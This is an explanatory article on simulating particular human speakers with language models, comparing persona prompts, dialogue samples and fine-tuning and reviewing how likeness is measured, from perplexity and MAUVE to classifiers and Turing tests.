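# Simulating Individual Speakers with Language Models by Persona Prompting and by Fine-Tuning on Their Dialogue

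## What does it mean to simulate one particular speaker?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Most people use one as an assistant that answers their questions, but it can also write what the human in a conversation would say. Some researchers want it to do this for one particular person, such as a member of a web forum or a customer of a bank. A model in that role is a *simulator*, and the real person whose next utterance it should produce is the *target speaker*.

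*A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang et al., 2026) expresses the task as a probability, $P(u_t \mid C_{t-1}, \Psi_p)$. Here $u_t$ is the next utterance, $C_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far, and $\Psi_p$ is the information the simulator has about the speaker $p$, such as their age and job or a folder of their old messages. A good simulator samples from the things this speaker might say next, producing the likelier ones more often.

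Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* that the same person in the same situation could say many different things. They therefore aim for a reply the person could plausibly have written, not necessarily the one the person wrote.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Reddit. A player of the video game Team Fortress 2 had asked why others dislike people who play the character Pyro, and had admitted to dying a lot. Someone answered that a frustrated player could pick another character. The first player's real reply was a rambling comparison that ended "when i get frustated i change to scout sniper or spy". Mistral-Small-24B, an open model, was given the same thread up to that point and produced "Ty, maybe im just disappointed that im not better".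 The two replies have almost no content in common, but the model's has the player's missing apostrophes and slightly sheepish tone. A stranger to the thread might well accept it, though it would fail a test that required the same content.

### Prediction, conditioning and training

A language model predicts *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the input is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. Because the choice is random, the same input can lead to a different reply on every run. Always picking the most probable token removes that variety and tends to make the text generic and repetitive.

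A *base model* has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text, much of it from the web. That text includes many people talking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, that predicting how a forum thread continues requires simulating the people in it, including their goals and writing styles. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model that developers have trained further on instructions paired with suitable responses, and usually on people's preferences between responses, until it answers as a helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues argue that this later training refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the base model can portray. Anyone who asks an ordinary chatbot to simulate a user is therefore using a model that has been trained extensively to play the assistant.

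What a model has learned is stored in its *weights*, the numbers (often billions of them) that turn an input into a prediction. *Conditioning* adds text to the input without changing the weights. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, a prompt changes only the context and the temporary activity inside the network. This holds even when the prompt contains worked examples and researchers call the effect "in-context learning". The effect lasts only while the text is in the input. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights by training the model on new text, here a real person's dialogue, so the effect persists when that text is no longer in the input.

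Changing every weight for every speaker would mean storing a full copy of the model for each one. An *adapter* is a small set of added weights that the developer trains while the original ones stay frozen. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used kind. It adds the product of two thin matrices to an original weight matrix $W_0$, so that the model computes with $W_0 + BA$ and training changes only $B$ and $A$. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size the paper cites for GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. If $B$ has four columns and $A$ four rows, together they hold about 98,000. $B$ starts at zero, so before training the adapted model behaves like the original. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3, one for each task, would take up about 35 terabytes, while one copy with a hundred adapters needs about 354 gigabytes. The same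 calculation applies to a hundred speakers.

### Three ways to tell the model who is speaking

Suppose the target speaker is Marta, a member of a gardening forum. Another member writes that slugs ate all their lettuces overnight and asks Marta what she does about slugs. The simulator has to write Marta's reply.

| Route | What the model receives before it writes Marta's reply | Weights |
|---|---|---|
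| Persona prompt | An instruction: "You are Marta, a 58-year-old bus driver in Leeds. You love gardening and have a dry sense of humour. Reply as Marta." Then the slug conversation. | Unchanged |
| Dialogue sample | Some of Marta's real earlier exchanges, with posts such as "blight again. third year. i talk to them now, makes no difference". Then the slug conversation, which breaks off after her name. | Unchanged |
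| Fine-tuning | Only the slug conversation, which breaks off after her name. Her earlier exchanges served as training data beforehand. | Changed |

A persona prompt depends on the choices of whoever wrote it. The writer of Marta's prompt chose to mention her age and job and to call her humour "dry", but left out her clipped sentences. A sample of her dialogue shows those sentences but may never reveal her age.

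Samples can be very short. The Team Fortress thread contained only three earlier messages by the player. Kang and colleagues gave base models each thread as plain text, with no instruction, ending in the target speaker's username and a colon. The model continued the text until another speaker's turn would begin. Instruction-tuned models received the same thread inside a command to continue the conversation as that user. The route and the type of model are therefore separate choices. Persona prompts usually go to instruction-tuned models and bare transcripts to base models, but an experiment that changes both at once cannot show which change affected the results.

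For fine-tuning, a developer would split Marta's archive into training examples, each pairing one of her messages with the conversation that led up to it. Training adjusts the model's weights, or those of an adapter, to make her message more probable given that conversation. Afterwards the prompt doesn't have to say who she is, though a developer can still include that.

The phrase "using dialogue samples" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean placing Marta's messages in the model's input, which is conditioning, or training the model on them, which is fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues, who make the case for short samples from individual people, only placed them in the input and did no fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues mix the methods. They fine-tune one model on many people's dialogue, then give it a new person's past messages together with a summary of that person's traits, which another model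 has written. (They keep the past messages separate from the conversation under test, since otherwise the model could simply copy the answer.)

The field's usual labels add to the confusion. *MUSE* (2026), a paper on simulating Chinese users, divides current simulators into prompting-based and fine-tuning-based ones, and describes prompting as instructing a ready-made model to adopt a persona. A base model that continues Marta's transcript fits neither category, because it is neither instructed nor fine-tuned.

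### An individual, a type and a user in general

Much user simulation does not try to imitate a particular person. Ni and colleagues distinguish kinds of simulated user by what the slot $\Psi_p$ contains. For a generic user, it contains nothing distinctive, and the simulator imitates an average member of the population. For a demographic type, it contains a short list of attributes such as age, interests or style. For an individual, it contains the person's own history, including chat logs and documents. Famous people are a special case because a name alone may be enough for the model to draw on what it learned about them in training.

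According to *AI YOU Town* (2026), a paper on digital twins of real people, a demographic simulation has to match the pattern of a group, while a simulation of an individual has to follow one person's behaviour and changing preferences over time. A good match to the group is weak evidence of a good match to any one person in it. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), models given only persona descriptors, a text to react to and an experimental condition reproduced several regularities in how people update their beliefs. The paper attributes this to group patterns being easy to compress. It warns that the same models may diverge substantially from people in single responses, though it did not test this.

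Kang and colleagues treat a base model as a mixture of many possible speakers. They explain that a few traits cannot pick out one speaker, because people vary far more than their demographics do and any short description fits many of them. If Marta's persona prompt is run twice, she may mention a husband in one run and be long divorced in the other. On their view the model has made no error, because the description fits both women and each run produces one of them. They advise adding every newly invented fact to the input before the next question, or starting from a *backstory*, a long first-person life narrative that narrows the possibilities to roughly one person. A backstory can make the simulated Marta consistent, but making her accurate requires information from the real Marta.

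### Two early versions

Researchers were giving models a speaker's own words, or a description of the speaker, before today's chatbots existed. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) addressed a problem with networks trained on millions of Twitter conversations. These networks tended to give what the paper called a consensus response, an average of everyone in the data. When their answers were specific, they contradicted each other. One network, asked in two different ways where it lived, answered Los Angeles and then Madrid.

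Li and colleagues' remedy was a vector for each speaker, a list of numbers that the network learned from that person's conversations and used at every word it produced. They trained vectors for 74,003 Twitter users, each with at least 60 conversational turns in the data. The users were not labelled by age or country, but those who answered alike ended up with similar vectors. If one British-sounding user had said where they lived, the network could therefore make a reasonable guess for another. The vectors improved predictions of what users wrote, and human judges found the answers more consistent. Li and colleagues also used television comedy scripts to build a version that took account of the listener, noting that Ross in *Friends* often talks differently to his sister than to Rachel.

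*Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) represents speakers with explicit descriptions instead of vectors that are hard to interpret. Crowdworkers wrote 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each, such as "I am a vegetarian. I like swimming." Other crowdworkers then chatted in pairs, each playing a persona, and their 10,907 dialogues make up the PERSONA-CHAT dataset. Models given the persona sentences along with the conversation predicted the next utterance better than models given only the conversation.

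The modern persona prompt comes from this design and shares one of its weaknesses. The personas described no real people, and workers were instructed to leave out their own personal information. Even if a model fit its description perfectly, there was no real person to compare it with. The speaker vectors of 2016, which were learned from real people's messages, are closer to fine-tuning.

### What simulators are for, and what makes a good one

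Developers use simulators to test assistants and to converse with them during training. Social scientists use simulators in place of survey respondents and experimental subjects. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026), for instance, replaced the participants in earlier human studies with base models given long backstories, and the results agreed well with the originals.

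A simulator that suits one purpose may not suit another. Bernard and Balog (2024) argue in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* that a simulator for training should behave as much like real users as possible, while a simulator for testing should correctly predict how well an assistant will perform with real users. In their experiments, improving a simulator for one of these aims did not necessarily improve it for the other.

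Simulations are mostly judged on realism, stereotyping and diversity, which have formal measures as well as everyday meanings. *Realism* is how well an utterance could pass for the target speaker's, or at least for some human's. *Stereotyping* is a bias towards what people suppose is typical of the speaker's group, as when a simulated Marta cannot use her phone because she is 58. *Diversity* is how much replies vary, both across repeated runs for one speaker and across different speakers, compared with the variation among real people.

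A simulator can do well on one of these and badly on another. Kang and colleagues discuss a Turing test in which judges compared a human's replies with a model's and took a GPT model for the human 70% of the time. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so these judges could tell the two apart but misidentified which was human. A model could score this high by always giving the most human-sounding reply, with no variety, and judges would pick it over real people because real people's replies vary.

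Simulated speech can also be varied without being realistic. For example, after a user asked a chatbot whether it was ChatGPT-4, the base version of Mistral-Small-24B continued the user's side of the conversation with "How can we make you the me?"

Even a simulator that predicts individuals accurately may not reproduce how much people's answers vary. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) cites a set of digital twins that reached an individual-level accuracy of 0.717, or 87.7% of the human ceiling, although their answers varied markedly less than people's. A simulator can get such a result by favouring the common answer, which is right for most people on most questions but wrong for those who differ. Stereotyping can produce accurate answers in the same way. A simulation of Marta built from what is typical of bus drivers her age will often be right and may sound natural, but the same method will make every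 other 58-year-old driver sound just like her.

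## How is the likeness of simulated speech measured?

Suppose a simulator has written Marta's answer about the slugs, and the forum has her real answer. The obvious measure is how similar the two are. A program can count the words and phrases they share, as the old translation measure *BLEU* does. It can also compare their meanings by turning each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are mostly unrelated.

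Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, made this comparison for replies that nine open models wrote in place of social media users. The median similarity to the real reply ranged from about 0.2 on Twitter/X to 0.3 on Bluesky. Because the same person could have replied in many ways, nobody knows what a good score would be, even though these look low. A fair baseline would be the similarity between two answers that Marta gave to the same message on different days, but the forum has only one. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, argue that scoring a text against a few reference texts suits translation, where the output has to match a target, but not open-ended writing, where many continuations are plausible.

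Other measures don't require the simulator to produce the speaker's actual reply. The table gives the value a perfect imitation of the speaker would get on each.

| Measure | What goes in | Value for a perfect imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | The speaker's real replies, and the probability the model gives each token in them | About the same as the model's perplexity on its own output |
| MAUVE | A collection of real replies and a collection of simulated ones | Close to 1 |
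| Self-BLEU and Vendi score | Several simulated replies to the same message | Unknown, unless the speaker also answered several times |
| Detectability | Human texts, simulated texts and a classifier trained to separate them | 50% accuracy |
| Classifier fool rate | Simulated replies and a yes-or-no classifier for the speaker | The rate at which the classifier accepts the speaker's real replies |
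| Speaker attribution accuracy | Simulated replies and a classifier that picks one speaker from a list | The classifier's accuracy on the speaker's real replies |
| Turing test with judges | A real and a simulated text or conversation, side by side | Judges choose the simulated one 50% of the time |

### Perplexity

Anyone with access to a model's token probabilities can look up how likely each token of Marta's real reply was. *Perplexity* condenses these probabilities into one number. For a reply of $T$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_T$, in a context $c$, the mean negative log-likelihood is

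$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t \mid c, y_{<t})$$

and the perplexity is $e^{\text{NLL}}$. Say the reply has four tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.04. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 2.30, 3.00 and 3.22, with a mean of 2.3 nats per token (a *nat* is the unit of a natural logarithm). Since $e^{2.3}$ is about 10, the perplexity is about 10. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

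Even a perfect simulator cannot reach a perplexity of 1, because people are unpredictable. Over many replies, the mean negative log-likelihood approaches $H(p^*) + \text{KL}(p^* \| p_\theta)$. The first term, $H(p^*)$, is the unpredictability of the human speech. The second, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is zero when the model's distribution $p_\theta$ equals the human distribution $p^*$ and grows as the two become more different. Perplexity on human text gives only the sum of these terms, not their separate values.

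Kang and colleagues compare each model's perplexity on human text with its perplexity on its own output. If a model writes as people do, its own text should be about as hard for it to predict as theirs. On Reddit threads, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B had a perplexity of 12.9 on the human replies and 16.5 on its own. The instruction-tuned version had perplexities of 32.2 and 2.8. It writes within a narrow range of text that it can predict easily, and people's real replies mostly fall outside that range. Similar perplexities are only weak evidence that a model writes like people, though, because two distributions can be equally unpredictable and have nothing in common.

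Perplexity on real replies also barely penalizes nonsense. If a model imitates people perfectly in half its replies and produces gibberish in the other half, it gives each real reply half the probability that a perfect imitator would. This adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, to the reply's total negative log-likelihood. For a twenty-token reply, that raises a perplexity of 10 to about 10.35.

A perplexity score means little outside the collection of text it was measured on. The base version of Mistral-Small-24B, for example, scored 10.7 on Reddit and 3.6 on WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Scores from models that split text into different tokens are not strictly comparable either. A model's perplexity on Marta's words may also be low only because the discussion is about slugs, which would make those words predictable from anyone. A researcher could check by replacing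 her earlier posts with another member's and seeing how much the perplexity rises.

### MAUVE

Pillutla and colleagues designed MAUVE to measure both how much a model writes what people wouldn't and how much it fails to write what they would. If $P$ is the distribution of human text and $Q$ is the model's, $\text{KL}(Q \| P)$ grows with the first kind of error and $\text{KL}(P \| Q)$ grows with the second.

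These divergences are often infinite. If half the replies on a forum are jokes and half are advice, and the model gives only advice, then $Q$ gives jokes a probability of zero and $\text{KL}(P \| Q)$ is infinite. Pillutla and colleagues avoid this by comparing both distributions with a blend, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$. In the forum example, an equal blend is 75% advice and 25% jokes. The model's divergence from this blend is 0.29 and the humans' is 0.14. Varying $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 gives more such pairs. MAUVE converts each divergence into $e^{-c\,\text{KL}}$, where $c$ is a scaling constant, plots the pairs as a curve and takes the area under it. The result lies between 0 and 1 and reaches 1 only if the distributions are identical.

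A program estimates the score from samples, because nobody can list the probability of every possible reply. It turns the human and simulated replies into embeddings, groups these into clusters, and counts how many replies of each kind each cluster contains. Kang and colleagues used roughly one cluster for every ten replies, or about a hundred for their 1,024 Reddit threads.

The clustering makes MAUVE scores unstable. *SOL* (2026), which proposes a rival measure, reports that the score for a single model and dataset changed with the number of texts and clusters. With the usual one cluster per ten texts, the score was still changing at 5,000 texts. The difference between a score of 0.95 in one study and 0.90 in another may therefore be due only to sample size.

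Clusters can also miss differences in style. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) found that MAUVE's clusters are sensitive to damage to a text's syntax or coherence, but not to several surface changes. The paper suggests this may help in ranking strong models, but it is a drawback when judging an imitation of Marta, because lower-case letters are part of how she writes.

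A larger gap is that Kang and colleagues embed only the replies, without the messages they answer or the speakers' names. Shuffling all the simulated replies, so that Marta answered a question about lettuces with another member's remark about roses, would not change the score. A MAUVE close to 1 means that the simulated replies, taken together, resemble the real ones, though the wrong people may be making them at the wrong moments.

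### Variety among replies to one message

To measure diversity, Kang and colleagues had each model answer the same message eight times and compared the eight replies with one another.

*Self-BLEU*, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in *Texygen* (2018), a toolkit for comparing text generators, measures shared wording. BLEU scores a text by how many of its short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts, with a penalty for being too short. Self-BLEU takes each reply in turn, uses all the others as its references, and averages the scores. In the notation of *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021), for a set of replies $S$,

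$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\text{BLEU}(x, S \setminus \{x\})$$

A lower Self-BLEU score means more variety. The score depends heavily on the maximum length of the word sequences the program counts. One generator in the *Texygen* tests scored 0.92 with sequences of up to two words and 0.41 with sequences of up to five. Self-BLEU also does not measure meaning, so eight rewordings of the same advice would look varied. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) notes that a model producing random words gets a perfect score.

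The *Vendi score* comes closer to counting different replies. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where a similar formula gives the effective number of species in a population. For $n$ replies, the program fills an $n \times n$ table $K$ with the similarity of every pair, usually from embeddings, with 1 for a reply and itself. It then computes the eigenvalues $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_n$ of $K/n$. These numbers add up to 1, and each group of identical replies that is unrelated to everything else contributes one eigenvalue equal to its share of the total. The score is

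$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

| Eight replies | Eigenvalues above zero | Sum in the exponent | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Seven identical, one unrelated | 7/8, 1/8 | 0.38 | 1.46 |
| Two unrelated groups of four identical replies | 1/2, 1/2 | ln 2 | 2 |
| All unrelated | 1/8, eight times | ln 8 | 8 |

Replies to the same message always have something in common, so real scores stay below 8. The highest score among Kang and colleagues' models was about 6.5. They also removed exact duplicates before calculating, which raises the score of a model that repeats itself. For example, seven identical replies and one different one become two replies, and the score rises from 1.46 to 2.

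The score also depends on which similarity measure is used. An embedding that mainly captures topic would place "slugs got the lot" and "Unfortunately, slugs have consumed all of my lettuces" very close together, though few people would write both.

Kang and colleagues treat a lower Self-BLEU and a higher Vendi score as better. That is reasonable for models known to be too uniform, but neither formula uses any human speech, and more variety isn't always more human. If someone asks Marta whether the plant sale is on Saturday, she has few sensible replies, so a simulator that gives eight unrelated answers imitates her badly. We don't know how much her replies would vary, because she answered only once. A base model that knows little about Marta may also write its eight replies as eight different people who all fit the sample, and together those replies will vary more than hers would.

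Friedman and Dieng therefore recommend using their score alongside a measure of quality. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) gives similar advice about diversity measures in general, because raising diversity can make text less clear.

### Classifiers for machines and for people

A *classifier* is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. Pagan and colleagues trained one, built on the small language model BERT, to distinguish simulated replies from an equal number of human ones, and tested it on texts it had not seen. Accuracy near 50% would mean it was only guessing. In their first round of tests, accuracy was at least 85% for all nine models.

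High classifier accuracy shows that simulated and human text differ, but not that the difference matters. On Twitter/X, for example, the numbers of hashtags and emoji were among the strongest clues. Low accuracy may just mean that the classifier is weak or misses some differences. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was among the harder models to detect, yet its replies differed from people's on more topics and emotions than most other models' replies did.

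Detectability measures whether simulated speech can be told apart from human speech in general. *Point of Order* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2025), which simulates court hearings and local government meetings, uses two classifier scores to measure likeness to a particular person.

For the *classifier fool rate*, they train a separate yes-or-no classifier $C_s$ for each speaker $s$, which learns to tell that person's utterances from everyone else's. The score is the share of the $N_s$ simulated utterances $x_i$ that the classifier accepts:

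$$\text{CFR}(s) = \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s}\mathbb{1}[C_s(x_i) = 1]$$

For *speaker attribution accuracy*, a single classifier $A$ picks one speaker from the whole list for each simulated utterance. The score is the share of the $N$ utterances $x_i$ that it assigns to the intended speaker $s_i$, or $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[A(x_i) = s_i]$. While the fool rate measures whether an utterance could be the speaker's, attribution accuracy measures whether it can be distinguished from the speech of the others on the list.

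Suppose Marta's forum has twenty regular members, of whom fifteen write long, careful posts and five, including Marta, write short ones without capitals. A simulator produces a hundred posts for Marta, such as "same here. lost the lot". Marta's own classifier has learned mainly to reject long, careful posts, so it accepts 90 of the simulated ones, a fool rate of 0.90. The classifier that must name one member spreads the posts over the five terse writers and attributes 20 to Marta, an attribution accuracy of 0.20. The simulator has reproduced the style these five members share, but not what distinguishes Marta from the other four.

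Merrill and Srivastava's results show the same gap, but smaller. Their best fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-72B had a fool rate of 0.61 and an attribution accuracy of 0.33. Part of the gap exists because picking one speaker from many is harder than answering yes or no. A random guess among the seven members of a school board would be right 14% of the time.

A simulator can do well on both scores by exaggerating the speaker's habits. If the simulated Marta answered every message with "blight again. third year", both classifiers might recognise her more reliably than the real Marta, who sometimes writes about other things. A good imitation should match the scores of the speaker's real utterances, not exceed them, so it helps to know those scores. Merrill and Srivastava's main figures also leave out speakers whom the classifiers could not recognise reliably from their real words, so the figures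 describe the more distinctive speakers.

### Human and model judges

The best-known test of likeness relies on human judges. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 284 participants, some undergraduates and the rest paid online workers. In each round, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a model on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human.

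OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was prompted to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who never ends a sentence with a full stop and mostly writes fewer than five words. Interrogators chose it as the human, over the real person it competed with, in 73% of rounds. (Kang and colleagues give this result as 70%.) Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56% of rounds with the same prompt. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 36% and LLaMa 38%, while ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%.

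The 19-year-old was invented, so the test showed that a model could pass for a human but not that it could pass for a particular person. The interrogators compared each conversation with their idea of how people and machines write. Their reasons mostly concerned style and the flow of the conversation. One cited a typo, and some who judged ELIZA to be human thought it too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

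Asking a judge to pick the human reply from a pair favors typical replies. Suppose that 60% of people's replies in a chat are short and casual, and the other 40% are odd in some way, such as stiff or off topic. The judge always picks a casual reply over an odd one, and guesses at random if both are casual. A model that writes only casual replies beats every odd human reply and half of the casual ones, so it wins 40% + 30% = 70% of rounds. A model that reproduces the human mixture exactly wins only 50%, though it is the better imitation. The judge sees one pair at a time, so it can't notice that the first model's replies are all casual. The problem is worse when a model is trained on the judge's verdicts, as with the Turing rewards of Wang and colleagues. Kang and colleagues cite work in which training on an automated judge's rewards made people's real replies less probable under the model.

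Kang and colleagues object that such judges can tell human and simulated conversations apart, and the objection is statistically sound. If both kinds of conversation came from the same distribution, no judge could favour either in the long run, so 73% is as much evidence of a difference as 27% would be.

Whether the model passed depends on the purpose. A confidently mistaken judge is a success for Jones and Bergen, who wanted to know whether a machine could stand in for a person without the other party noticing, but a failure for someone who needs simulated people to behave like a sample of real ones. A result near 50% isn't conclusive either, because it can combine groups that leaned in opposite directions. LLaMa's 56% combines 45% among the undergraduates with 65% among the online workers.

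In signal detection theory, *sensitivity*, or $d'$, measures how well a judge can tell two kinds of text apart. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed judges pairs of short written answers, one human and one from a model, in either order. Sensitivity is $z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms})$. Hits are the share of pairs with the target first in which the judge correctly says "first". False alarms are the share of pairs with the target second in which the judge wrongly says "first". The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A judge who cannot tell the texts apart scores 0, and one who is reliably wrong scores below 0.

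GPT-4, acting as judge, had a sensitivity of 0.79 when asked which answer came from an AI and −1.11 when asked which came from a human. An unbiased judge with a sensitivity of −1.11 would be right about 29% of the time. Both times, GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer, which was usually the AI's.

Zhao and colleagues also separate the information in a text from a judge's ability to use it. When people had to pick the human answer from pairs of human and GPT-5 answers, their sensitivity was only 0.27. A simple statistical model using twelve features, including punctuation and typing errors, distinguished the same answers with 92.5% accuracy, and GPT-5 as judge reached a sensitivity of 2.01. Many people still looked at length, which had distinguished GPT-4's answers from human ones but did not distinguish GPT-5's. A simulator that fools human judges may therefore still be easy to tell from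 a human by other means.

Model judges are not reliably better than human judges. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), where people and models talked in groups, human judges were right 72% of the time and model judges did worse. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turns 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's transcripts into a standard test for model judges. The explanations model judges give also need checking. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5's explanations cited greater detail as a sign of an AI, although its choices treated detail as a sign of a human.

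People who know the speaker should judge how closely simulated speech resembles theirs. In *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), seven friends of a volunteer and five strangers who had read a short profile ranked the volunteer's real replies alongside simulated ones. The friends most often put the real reply first, while the strangers ranked some simulated replies above the real ones. The strangers had no way to recognise the volunteer, so text that sounded human was enough to satisfy them.

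Even friends can struggle to tell a person from an impersonator in a text chat. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) first ran its test with only human participants. Groups of three people who knew each other well chatted by text for up to ten minutes about a set topic, such as rescuing an elephant from a skyscraper. One of them, the interrogator, had to work out which of the other two was the named friend and which was pretending to be. Interrogators were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is no better than guessing at that sample size, and those who were wrong reported 72% confidence on average. The study later replaced the human impersonator with a model given the lead author's old messages and autobiography, and friends and colleagues picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. This result might look more impressive without the human rounds, which show that the model did about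 as well as an ordinary friend.

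## What does a role-play prompt do, and why does the result sound like an assistant?

A persona prompt usually describes a person and also gives that person a task, a writing style and a point at which to stop. *LLM Roleplay* (Tamoyan, Schuff and Gurevych, 2024), which had models play people using a chatbot, prints its prompts in full. The table shows the parts of its prompt beside their equivalents in a prompt in which Marta asks a chatbot about slugs.

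| Part | In *LLM Roleplay* | For Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | Age group, gender, race, education, and whether English is the person's first language | "You are Marta, a 58-year-old bus driver in Leeds." |
| Goal | A task with several steps, such as finding walking tours in France that involve no serious climbing | "Find out how to save your lettuces from slugs." |
| Style | Simple, brief and casual, with no greeting and no thanks | "Write short messages without capitals." |
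| Staying in role | A reminder with every chatbot answer to be "suspicious, curious, and demanding" | "Never offer help or say that you are an AI." |
| Stopping | Write only an agreed word once the goal is met | "Write FINISH when you know what to do." |

An instruction-tuned model takes a conversation between a user and an assistant as input, and it always writes the assistant's turns. Tamoyan and colleagues worked around this by asking the model, as an assistant, what message it would send a chatbot to reach a given goal. The model had to put the message in double quotes so that a program could extract it and send it to the chatbot. The program then gave the chatbot's answer to the model inside another instruction.

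The outputs still sound like an assistant. One that the paper presents as a successful example begins "Sure, I can help you with that! Here's the prompt:" before switching to a runner asking about race times. Vicuna-13B, one of the four models tested, went on to write the chatbot's answer as well in 69% of its outputs, compared with about 5% for GPT-4. Three of the style instructions prohibit greeting, thanking, and being overly friendly, which are all usual in assistants' writing.

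For their human test, Tamoyan and colleagues had 20 people work through ten tasks each with the chatbot Llama-2-13B. Llama-2, Mixtral, Vicuna and GPT-4 then played the same people doing the same tasks. Twenty new participants each saw 40 pairs of dialogues, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick the simulated one. They failed in 33.75% of the 800 pairs. The failure rate was 44% for Mixtral, 35% for GPT-4, 33.5% for Llama-2 and 22.5% for Vicuna. Tamoyan and colleagues treat 50% as perfect, but they appear to count "not sure" answers as failures, so a perfect imitation would score somewhat above 50%.

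These figures are out of date, since all four models are several generations old. The participants were also a narrow group, all with a master's or doctoral degree. The prompt gave only five broad traits, so a model could at best imitate a type of person rather than a particular participant.

### The assistant inside the model

Marks and colleagues' view is that assistant training refines one character out of many, which suggests that this character acts out the role described in a role-play prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the character in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They examined the models' *activations*, the temporary numbers a network computes as it processes text.

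The researchers listed 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive. They wrote five prompts for each role and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over only the answers in which it took on the role. Each average is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the researchers then searched for the directions in which these points differ most.

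The leading direction was almost the same in all three models. Characters such as bards and ghosts lie towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. When the model answered as itself, its activations fell almost at the consultants' end, about 3% of the full range from the edge. On the next nine directions it was much nearer the middle. Lu and colleagues define the *assistant axis* as

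$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{a}_{\text{roles}}$$

where $\bar{a}_{\text{assistant}}$ is the model's average activation when it answers as itself and $\bar{a}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over all the roles it played.

Adding or subtracting a multiple of $v$ while the model writes changes how fully it takes on a role. The researchers tried this with 50 roles close to the assistant. Models tend to adopt these roles while still calling themselves AI. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it named the laboratory that developed it. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. A stronger push made models write mystical, theatrical prose.

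A prompt can therefore leave a model only partly in role, especially if the role resembles an assistant's job. The experiment did not test whether the pushed models sounded like real people, and inventing a childhood in São Paulo does not make a model's imitation of an actual economist more accurate. Lu and colleagues also found traces of the axis in base models. When they pushed these models towards the assistant end, the models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants. The assistant voice seems to build on a helpful professional character that the model had already learned from human text.

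### Does assistant training make models worse at predicting people?

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a much larger scale, though mostly outside conversation. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one task, people pressed E if a word existed in English and R if it did not. In the sample transcript, a participant mistakenly pressed R for "seaplane". A good model of people has to give such mistakes a realistic probability.

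The researchers compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with versions trained further, measuring the negative log-likelihood each model gave to the human responses. The base model had the lower, and therefore better, score in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$) for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small.

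These effects are small but consistent, and they have grown. Across successive generations of Qwen, the gap for instruction-tuned models widened from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models improved over the same generations, so a newer assistant is not necessarily a better stand-in for a person. Binz and colleagues also found that a model's most probable answer matched the human choice less often after further training, so greater certainty in the same answer does not fully explain the gap.

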